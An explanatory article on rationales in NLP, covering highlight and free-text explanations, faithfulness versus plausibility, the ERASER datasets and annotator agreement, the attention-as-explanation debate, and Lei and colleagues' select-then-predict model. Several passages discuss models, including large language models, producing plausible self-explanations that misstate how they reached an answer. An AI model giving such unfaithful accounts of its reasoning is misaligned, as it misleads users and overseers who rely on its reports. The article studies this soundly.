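# Extractive and Free-Text Rationales in NLP, and What They Teach About Judging Language Models' Self-Explanations

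## What is a rationale, and when does it explain a model?

In natural language processing (NLP), a rationale is a justification, given by a person or a model, that accompanies a label or an answer. Researchers began collecting rationales from people around 2007. Mostly between 2016 and 2022, they built systems that produce rationales and tests of whether those rationales reflect how the system reached its output. Large language models will justify almost any answer on request, and the older research bears on how far anyone should believe those justifications.

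A short invented film review is enough to show the two main kinds of rationale:

> The new Spielberg film has a thin plot, but I enjoyed every minute and would happily sit through it again.

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a review is positive or negative. This review is labeled positive. An extractive rationale, or highlight, consists only of words from the input. For this review, it might be "enjoyed every minute" and "happily sit through it again". A free-text rationale justifies the label in new words, such as "The reviewer finds fault with the plot but wants to see the film again, and people rarely go back to films they dislike."

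The highlight is quick to read and easy to check against the review. It points to evidence but cannot show how that evidence bears on the label. Adding "thin plot" to the highlight would not help, because nothing would mark those words as a point against the film. The free-text rationale can weigh the complaint against the praise and bring in a general fact about filmgoers that is not in the review.

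For some tasks, an explanation needs a fact from outside the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of explanations, gives the example of two sentences about a race dog, labeled "contradiction". In one the dog runs on a track, and in the other he runs around his yard. No selection of words from the two sentences contains the link between them, but the free-text explanation supplies it: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

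This freedom makes free-text rationales harder to test. An experimenter can delete highlighted words from a review and check whether the model's output changes. That test can't be applied to the remark about people going back to films, because the remark isn't in the review.

### From training aid to explanation

Rationales entered NLP as a way to reduce the amount of training data needed. A label alone doesn't identify which words in a document were responsible for it, so a learning algorithm needs many labelled documents to find out. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators also mark the reasons for their labels. The guidelines asked them to highlight words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see a film, but didn't require them to mark every one. One of the three researchers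 marked up 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review.

The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple model that here gave each word a weight and added the weights. For every training review, the researchers made copies, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. They trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With rationales for only half of those reviews, it reached 91.7%. In a timing study, three of the four annotators needed roughly twice as long to label a review and mark phrases as they did just to label it.

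These highlights recorded why a person chose a label, and Zaidan and colleagues did not claim that they explained the classifier. Their results also gave reason not to read the highlights that way. A classifier trained on only the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed, so the unmarked text contained plenty of evidence a classifier could use. Annotators also did not always agree on which label a phrase supported. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one.

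The purpose of rationales changed as neural networks replaced earlier classifiers. The networks were more accurate but much harder to inspect. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a network that selects a short piece of the input and makes its prediction from that piece. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the ideal selection would be a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The network was trained without human rationales, which Lei and colleagues present as a difference from the 2007 work. The word "rationale" now also covered the machine's basis for its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue against this use because it attributes human-like intent to the selection of words, and they prefer the term "highlight".

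The 2016 network was recurrent, meaning that it read a text word by word and carried a running summary forward. Later work on rationales mostly used BERT and T5, two Google models that had already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. BERT is suited to assigning labels, while T5 generates text, so it can produce an explanation as well as a label. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) used the base version of T5 for its experiments, which has 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

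Researchers usually trained a separate copy of such a model for each task, on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that instead took on new tasks from a written instruction and a few examples, with no further training. Most tests of rationales date from the period when each task had its own model, and a film-review classifier could output only "positive" or "negative".

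### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale can be good in two separate ways. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people or matches what they would say. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an influential opinion paper, centres on this distinction, which is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses the same two criteria and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve their goals.

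Real classifiers give reason to keep the two apart. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a simple classifier that had learned from film reviews to treat not only "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" but also "animated" and "spielberg" as strong signs of a positive review. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) likewise reports sentiment classifiers that were sensitive to mentions of a film's genre.

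Suppose a classifier of this kind reads the invented review. It gives "Spielberg" a weight of +2.0, "enjoyed" +0.4, "happily" +0.3, "thin" −0.9, and every other word zero. It adds the weights and labels the review positive if the total is above zero.

| Text that the classifier sees | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole review | +1.8 | positive |
| Only "enjoyed every minute" and "happily sit through it again" | +0.7 | positive |
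| The review without those two phrases | +1.1 | positive |
| Only "Spielberg" | +2.0 | positive |
| The review without "Spielberg" | −0.2 | negative |

Most people would mark the two pleasant phrases, but these are misleading as an explanation of this classifier because most of the positive total comes from the director's name. Highlighting "Spielberg" alone would look silly, but it would be much more accurate. It would also be more useful to a developer, who could see that the classifier is liable to label a review of a Spielberg film positive even when the reviewer hated the film.

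The table also contains the two tests that later research relied on most. A rationale is sufficient if the model reaches nearly the same output from the rationale alone. It is comprehensive if the model loses confidence in its output when the rationale is removed. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, turned both tests into scores. Its comprehensiveness score reuses the 2007 idea of copying a text with phrases deleted. In the example, the model gives the right label from the pleasant phrases alone, but it also gives that label when they are removed. The director's name does well on both tests.

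Results are this clean only when a model adds up the separate effects of words. In a neural network, the effect of "enjoyed" can depend on a "never" three words earlier, so the effect of deleting a word is harder to interpret.

### Why human agreement is the wrong test

The easiest way to score a model's highlights is to compare them with highlights made by people. DeYoung and colleagues include such comparisons in their benchmark but classify them as measures of plausibility, which do not show whether the model relied on the highlighted words.

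Jacovi and Goldberg give the underlying reason, which is that judging whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing how the model reached its decision, and a person who knew that would not need the explanation. People can only judge whether the highlight fits their own way of deciding. In the example above, the list of weights reveals the role of "Spielberg", which a person could not have discovered by reading the review, however carefully. The same reasoning counts against using correct labels to evaluate explanations. An explanation should be able to account for a model's mistakes, and a human case for the right answer does not show why a model gave the wrong one.

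They also reject the more practical test of whether people make better decisions when they see the explanations. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with the computation. They acknowledge that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect. The harm is clearest in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

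The argument cuts both ways, since a highlight that no person would have chosen may still be faithful. It also leaves open what a proper test would be. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions, which researchers had seldom spelled out:

- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently therefore fails.
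- Under the prediction assumption, a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Changing "film" to "movie" in the review, with no change in the output, should then leave the explanation much as it was.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete words depend on it.

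Each of these assumptions can fail. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods. The weights in the table satisfy the linearity assumption only because the example was designed that way, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse that assumption.

They also called for researchers to report degrees of faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for one region of inputs but not another. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. The literature already contained many demonstrations that one method or another was "not faithful", and they thought this was unproductive.

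This standard is sensible, but they left others to devise the scale. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the operational details as under-specified. Until there is an agreed scale, the judge in the courtroom learns little from being told that an explanation is "fairly faithful".

### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

Methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. One deletes words one at a time and records how the output changes. Another, LIME, runs the model on many altered versions of an input and fits a simple, readable model to the results. A built-in explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. In the network of Lei and colleagues, for example, one part selects words and another predicts from those words alone.

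*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a long dispute over which models can be explained. One side holds that only models designed for explanation can be. The other holds that any model can be explained with enough effort, and that general methods are more valuable because industry prefers off-the-shelf models. Madsen and colleagues find the results of both approaches disappointing. After-the-fact methods that supposedly measure the same thing often disagree about which words matter.

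Built-in explanations have failed in less obvious ways. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each position in a text, may not show which words mattered, though many researchers read them that way. In a recurrent network, the representation at the position of "Spielberg" already includes information from the surrounding words, so a high weight there need not mean that the name was important. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other. Even when a model's design guarantees which words reached the part that makes the prediction, it doesn't explain why another part selected those words.

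Free-text rationales fit neither category well. A self-rationalizing model, such as the version of T5 that Wiegreffe and colleagues examined, learns to write both an answer and an explanation, but its design doesn't force the answer to depend on the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote its developers' warning that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

The self-explanations of large language models, meaning the reasons they give when asked about an answer, have the same problem. Madsen and colleagues see some hope because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the relevant information could in principle be available. But the training relies on people's views of what a good explanation looks like, and those people cannot see inside the model either, so it directly rewards explanations for being plausible and only accidentally for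 being faithful.

### Carrying the old tests over

Researchers now disagree about whether the tests described above are useful here. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Even a missing comma can change an answer. And a model may still assign a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

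That last behaviour can be read in more than one way. If a model attributes its answer to "enjoyed every minute" and gives the same answer without those words, its explanation may have been false. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that reading, but they also hold that deletion tests are unsuitable for these models. It is equally possible that the phrase did affect the first answer and that the model guessed once the words were removed. The test alone cannot show which happened. Self-explanations can still be informative. Mayne and colleagues used realistic variations of the input instead of deletions, and found that the explanations of 18 recent models helped an observer predict their answers.

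A test designed for small classifiers can reveal something about a large language model's self-explanations only if at least four conditions hold. The explanation must include a checkable claim, such as that particular words influenced the answer. Deleting those words must deprive the model of the information, and the model must handle the remaining text in its usual way. Any change in the answer must also be larger than the changes between repeated runs of the same prompt. A film-review classifier with fixed weights meets this last condition automatically, but for a large language model each of the four needs evidence.

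## What do people mark or write when asked to justify a label?

Paid annotators produce most human rationales, and what they mark depends on what researchers ask them to do. For ERASER, the best-known collection, DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets into one format. Each example has an input, a label and a human highlight.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average length in tokens | Evidence marked | Cohen's kappa |
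|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | Enough; all of it in 125 documents | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | Enough; all of it in 199 documents | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | Enough; all of it in the 200 test reviews | 0.71 |
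| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,200 | 327 | All, more or less | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,100 | 303 | All, more or less | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a commonsense question | 10,900 | 28 | All, more or less | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 568,900 | 16 | All, more or less | 0.74 |

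Highlights vary in length as much as the texts do. A marked passage averages about two tokens (roughly, words or punctuation marks) in e-SNLI and 110 in BoolQ.

The column on evidence matters most for scoring a model against these highlights. An annotator who has found one decisive sentence can reasonably stop there, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to go through some of the documents again and mark everything relevant. This took about five minutes for a film review and 31 minutes for a trial report, and the trial reports required medical professionals. In the validation data, the exhaustive highlights covered 19% of a film review, up from about 7% in the original annotations, and 4.5% of a trial report, up from 1.4%.

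When an annotator marks only some of the evidence for a label, a model that finds all of it will have much of its selection counted as wrong. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel et al., 2025) describes this problem in medical coding, where a model assigns standard diagnosis codes to hospital notes. An earlier dataset had 14 marked passages per document, often only one for each code, while the paper's own annotators marked 36. Scored against the earlier dataset, a model that pointed to a second mention of the same drug would lose credit for a correct choice.

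It is also hard to tell afterwards which kind of highlight a dataset contains. DeYoung and colleagues list e-SNLI as having all the evidence marked, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, because e-SNLI's creators accepted explanations of a contradiction that gave only one of several reasons. Other researchers have questioned the same claim about FEVER. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that dataset creators publish their annotation instructions word for word, because readers can't reliably tell the kind of highlight from a paper's short summary of them.

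### Measuring agreement and overlap

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Take the invented review of the Spielberg film, which has 20 words. Suppose one annotator marks "enjoyed every minute" and "happily sit through it again", and another marks only "I enjoyed every minute". Both mark the same three words and both leave the same 11 unmarked, so they agree on 14 words, or 70%. That sounds better than it is, because most words go unmarked anyway. With one person marking eight words and the other four, random marking would produce agreement on 56% of them:

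(8/20 × 4/20) + (12/20 × 16/20) = 0.56

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The ERASER agreement figures range from 0.62 to 0.85, which DeYoung and colleagues call substantial or better. The figures for film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI are inflated because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own. The highest figure, for FEVER, also deserves caution because it is based on 24 documents that members of the research team marked themselves.

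Similar measures compare a model's highlight with a person's. Suppose the shorter highlight above is the model's and the longer one is the human standard. Three of the model's four words are in the human highlight, so precision is 0.75. The model found three of the human's eight words, so recall is 0.375. Token F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.5.

Intersection over union (IOU) compares whole phrases by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. "I enjoyed every minute" and "enjoyed every minute" share three of four words, so their IOU is 0.75. ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match and then computes F1 over phrases. Here the model's only phrase counts as a full match despite the extra "I", but the model misses one of the two human phrases, so its F1 is 0.67.

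Some methods score every word instead of picking a fixed set. For these, ERASER lowers a cutoff through the scores, computes precision and recall at each step, and reports the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC). A method that ranks every human-marked word above every other word gets 1. AUPRC needs to be compared with a baseline, because random scores got 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. A result of 0.6 would be far better than random on Evidence Inference's trial reports but barely better on CoS-E's commonsense questions.

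All of these measures give higher scores to rationales that resemble people's. The highlight "Spielberg" would get a token F1 of zero, even though it was the most accurate account of the invented classifier.

### Explanations in people's own words

Two of the seven datasets also have free-text explanations, which ERASER leaves out. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started from about 570,000 pairs of short sentences in the SNLI dataset. Each pair has a premise followed by a hypothesis, and is labeled "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict and "neutral" otherwise. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each pair with its label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. In one pair, the premise describes an adult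 holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The highlighting rules differed by label. Workers had to mark at least one word of the premise for an entailment and at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues wanted to stop workers from confusing the two sentences, and they treated the highlights as a step towards the written explanation. The restriction on neutral pairs makes their highlights poor evidence of how people reason. If the premise mentions a man in white shorts and the hypothesis has him running on the sidewalk, the words "running on the sidewalk" cannot show by themselves that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis.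 Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that highlighting cannot justify a neutral label.

Some workers also filled in a formula instead of writing an explanation. A common one for neutral pairs was "Just because", then the whole premise, then "doesn't mean" and the whole hypothesis. The creators compiled a list of such templates, searched the dataset for close matches and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment. In entailment pairs, the hypothesis often nearly repeats part of the premise, so there is little to explain, and workers tended to restate it or give only one of the reasons required.

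Even after this cleaning, most explanations followed one of 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović do not regard every such pattern as a fault, because good explanations will look alike if a task has only a few kinds of reason. They suggest running a pilot to check for this before banning templates.

CoS-E, the dataset introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), had looser rules and worse results. Workers saw a multiple-choice question with the correct answer and were asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They highlighted words in the question and then wrote an explanation of at least four words. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the answer was "have fun", and a worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger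 with friends indicates a good time."

Many of the others have nothing to do with the question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) reports that about 20% of the explanations in the second version of the dataset, called 1.1 or 1.11, come from a small set of repeated, unrelated texts. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 529 copies of "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, which is just long enough to pass the four-word check. They think a single worker probably wrote them all. Another 522 explanations say only "this word is the most relevant" or something close to it. Scoring a model by its similarity to the explanations in this version therefore partly rewards it for reproducing filler.

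Other researchers later rewrote the CoS-E explanations for the same questions, creating a dataset called ECQA. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) describes how they collected one sentence about each answer choice and combined the sentences into an explanation of why the wrong answers are wrong as well as why the right one is right. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) prints both versions for a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, where the answer is "meow". CoS-E has "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", and ECQA has "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." The ECQA explanation at least addresses the choice. But the other options include "shed fur" and "sleep all day", which cats also do, so the question has several right answers, and no explanation can fix that.

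Careful workers also explain the same label differently. Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each test pair and compared them using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. The third explanation scored only 22.5 against the first two. Explanations from a model they trained scored 22.4, although only about a third of those they checked were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand instead.

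### When the label itself is in dispute

People disagree more when the label is a matter of judgment. *HateXplain* (2020) introduced a dataset of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their decision. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, where 1 is again perfect agreement. Agreement was higher, at 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights, in a dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments that two experts sorted into only two categories.

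Some of the labels look wrong to specialists as well. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model had disagreed with HateXplain's label. They judged 335 of them problematic, including posts labeled normal that insulted people for their identity. The researchers reviewed only disagreements, so their result doesn't measure the error rate in the other two-thirds of the test posts. But when a label is doubtful, there is less reason to hold a model to the highlights that justify it.

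Better training of annotators helps up to a point. *X-MuTeST* (2026), another hate-speech dataset, reports that agreement was too low at first but rose after the annotators attended further guidance sessions and marked the posts again. They may have come to understand the task better, or they may simply have learned the same convention. One convention in this dataset was to mark no words in a post that was not hateful, because it contained no hate to highlight.

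More generally, Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators in many datasets explain labels that other people assigned. If annotators are unsure about a label, their explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that the same person give the label and the reason, or at least that researchers ask whether the person agrees with the label. They also advise having a second group of workers edit the first group's text and collecting several explanations per example. If an example has only one explanation, a model that gives a different but equally good reason will get a low score.

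### Does training on human rationales improve models?

Training on human rationales improved accuracy in some early studies but not in others. Highlights clearly improved Zaidan and colleagues' film-review classifier. Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on CoS-E questions accompanied by human explanations and tested it on questions without them. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.5%, or about 16 more correct answers out of 950. It reached 89.8% when the model also received human explanations during the test, but the people who wrote them had seen the answers, and 58% of the explanations contained the answer. Camburu and colleagues' model scored 84.0% whether or not it also learned to produce explanations.

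These experiments don't test whether the annotators' time would have been better spent labeling more examples. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on cancer pathology reports. The task was to identify which of 69 possible sites a cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted the supporting words while checking diagnoses assigned by software. The highlights averaged about 14 words, or 4% of a report. The researchers added each one to the training data as a separate short text with the same label as its report. As a control, they added the same number of new labeled reports. They tested two versions of a model built for long clinical texts, one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

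| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, model with phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| The same reports plus 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| The same reports plus 96,679 further reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Rationales alone | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports with the rationales removed | 88.1% | 90.0% |

More than doubling the number of training texts with rationales gained less than half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The new reports helped more in both cases. Rationales gave the second model a larger gain on a score that weights rare and common cancers equally, raising it from 0.597 to 0.617, but new reports raised it to 0.625. Adding fewer rationales, for only ten common cancers, generally made the models slightly worse overall. Metzner and colleagues advise anyone whose goal is accuracy to label more documents.

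The comparison is slightly unfair to rationales because it matches the number of added texts rather than their cost, and marking a phrase in a report that someone is already reading may add little expense. The added texts were also short fragments, unlike the full reports in the test. Metzner and colleagues had also tried using the highlights to guide the model within each report, but this worked less well in preliminary experiments.

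Keeping only the better rationales, as judged by sufficiency, brought no reliable benefit. For the model with phrase attention, accuracy was 90.4% both with all the rationales and without the least sufficient ones.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether training models to attend to the words people highlight improves their results. The researchers used four models of 110 to 160 million parameters and six datasets, including HateXplain and e-SNLI, divided into 14 tasks. During training, they penalized a model when its attention weights departed from the human highlights. Averaged over three runs, the penalty improved results in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Most of BERT's gains held up after allowing for variation between runs, but none of GPT-Neo's did.

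The penalty most clearly helped BERT recognize arguments about topics absent from its training data, improving the F1 score by 14%, compared with 1% for familiar topics. A model that has learned the vocabulary of one debate is likely to do worse on another, and the highlights may have led BERT to focus on words that signal an argument in any debate.

Kamp and colleagues found no significant relationship across datasets between the sufficiency of highlights, meaning how well they support the right label by themselves, and how much they helped in training. They had expected more sufficient highlights to help more. Within datasets, the models often did better on examples where the highlight was less sufficient. This is partly a result of the formula, which subtracts the probability of the right label given the highlight from its probability given the full text. A large difference means low sufficiency,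 and it can occur only if the model favored the right label when it saw the full text.

In HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues compared highlights containing every word that any annotator had marked with highlights containing only the words that all of them had marked. The broader version was mostly better for training. Words that only one person marks may still carry information, and requiring full agreement discards it.

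### A person's reasons for a label

Rajani and colleagues asked workers to justify "the predicted output", but showed them the dataset's correct answer rather than a model's prediction. In e-SNLI, workers also explained labels that had come with the sentences. These workers wrote arguments for a label, often one that somebody else had chosen, and their arguments may not describe how they would have decided themselves. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that people struggle to explain some judgments, such as whether someone is lying, even after intensive training.

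A model may not need the words that people give as good reasons for a label. Specialists highlighted the evidence for the diagnosis in the pathology reports, but the model with phrase attention reached 90.0% accuracy whether it was trained on complete reports or on reports with the highlighted words removed. This fits what Zaidan and colleagues found with film reviews.

Training a model on human highlights does not remove this gap and can make it harder to see. In the pathology study, models that learned from both reports and rationales gave more attention to the words that specialists had marked, but their accuracy barely changed. Because the training had pushed the models towards those words, the similarity between their highlights and the specialists' is weak evidence that they relied on those words for the diagnosis, even though a doctor might find such highlights more convincing.

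## How does a model that selects its evidence before predicting work?

The 2016 network of Lei and colleagues is a select-then-predict model. One part, the selector, picks words from a text, and the other, the predictor, makes its prediction from those words alone. A dispute over attention weights three years later shows most clearly why researchers would want this design.

### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

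Many text classifiers of the time had an attention layer. A recurrent network first turned each word into a list of numbers, called its state, which also reflected the surrounding words. The attention layer then gave every state a positive weight, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted average:

average = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the state for the first word and α₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so they can look like each word's share of the responsibility for the prediction.

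Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading in two ways. They first compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.37 on film reviews. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. The mixing of neighboring words therefore seems to explain much of the low agreement.

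Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else in the model fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. A different set of weights that emphasized "was" gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different from the originals as possible that changed the output by no more than 0.01. Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words seem to decide the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the output considerably.

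Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is but is not a fail-safe indicator.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for one text at a time, whereas a real model computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the model. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces them to a single number, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights lead to the same number. Another possible explanation also does not make the original one false.

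"Attention is not not Explanation" reports tests that gave some support to each side. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did almost as well as one with learned weights (F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). The paper excludes these datasets from its argument because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It then describes complete models successfully trained to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's F1 score although its weights differed by 0.4 on average, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69.

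However, the substitute weights were less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. Learned attention is therefore not arbitrary, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model in its attention weights. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from small recurrent classifiers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that these have a single attention mechanism, unlike the Transformers (the family that includes BERT) that replaced them.

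A word with an attention weight of zero can still influence a recurrent network's prediction, because the network's states for neighboring words also reflect that word. The only sure way to keep a word from affecting the prediction is to remove it before the predicting network reads the text. Jain and Wallace mention this "hard" selection as a promising alternative, since the selected words are responsible for the output by construction.

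### The 2016 model, step by step

The model of Lei and colleagues handles a text as follows:

1. The selector, a recurrent network that reads the whole text in both directions, gives each word a probability of selection.
2. It draws a mask at random from these probabilities, with a one for every word it keeps and a zero for every word it drops.
3. The predictor, a separate network with its own parameters, reads only the kept words and outputs a rating between 0 and 1.
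4. During training, a formula assigns a cost to the result, and the training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce it.

In the simpler of two versions, the selector decides on each word separately once it has read the text. In the other, it also takes into account which earlier words it has kept, which makes it easier to pick out phrases. (The names vary confusingly between papers. Lei and colleagues call the predictor the "encoder", while DeYoung and colleagues use that word for the selector.)

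Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Its only guidance is the cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × selected words + λ₂ × switches

The squared error is low when the predictor can recover the rating from the selected words. The second term keeps the selection short. The third term penalizes switches, which are places where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, so it favors phrases over scattered words. Three adjacent words in the middle of a text cause two switches, one on each side, while three separated words cause six. The researcher chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much each selected word and each switch adds to the loss.

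Suppose the invented Spielberg review came with a rating of four stars out of five, or 0.8. The table uses λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, both among the values Lei and colleagues used. The predicted ratings are made up.

| Selection | Predicted rating | Squared error | Words | Switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| "enjoyed every minute" | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 3 | 2 | 0.0046 |
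| "Spielberg", "enjoyed", "happily" | 0.78 | 0.0004 | 3 | 6 | 0.0049 |
| The whole review | 0.79 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0.0061 |

The phrase has the lowest loss even though the scattered words and the whole review both give better predictions. With λ₂ set to zero, the scattered words would have the lowest loss, at 0.0013 against 0.0034. The highlight a user sees therefore depends partly on a preference for readable phrases that the researcher built in. The penalties also matter in practice. Selecting 13% of an average 145-word beer review adds about 0.006 to the loss, not far below the average squared error of 0.0087 for a network that reads the full text.

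### Why the model has to guess during training

Ideally, training would minimize the expected cost, meaning the cost of every possible mask multiplied by that mask's probability and added up:

expected cost = Σ p(mask) × cost(mask)

A 20-word review has 2²⁰ possible masks, just over a million, and a 145-word review has more than 10⁴³. No computer can add up that many terms, so Lei and colleagues draw a few masks at random.

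This also makes the selector harder to train. Neural networks normally learn using the gradient, which measures how the training loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. But once the selector has drawn a mask, raising a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 does not change that mask, so the usual calculation gives no information about how to adjust the selector.

A method known as REINFORCE gets around this. It relies on a rule from calculus, that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

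gradient of expected cost
= Σ cost(mask) × gradient of p(mask)
= Σ p(mask) × cost(mask) × gradient of log p(mask)

The last line is again an average over masks, weighted by their probabilities, so we can estimate it from a few sampled masks. The predictor is easier to train because we can calculate its gradient for any given mask by ordinary backpropagation.

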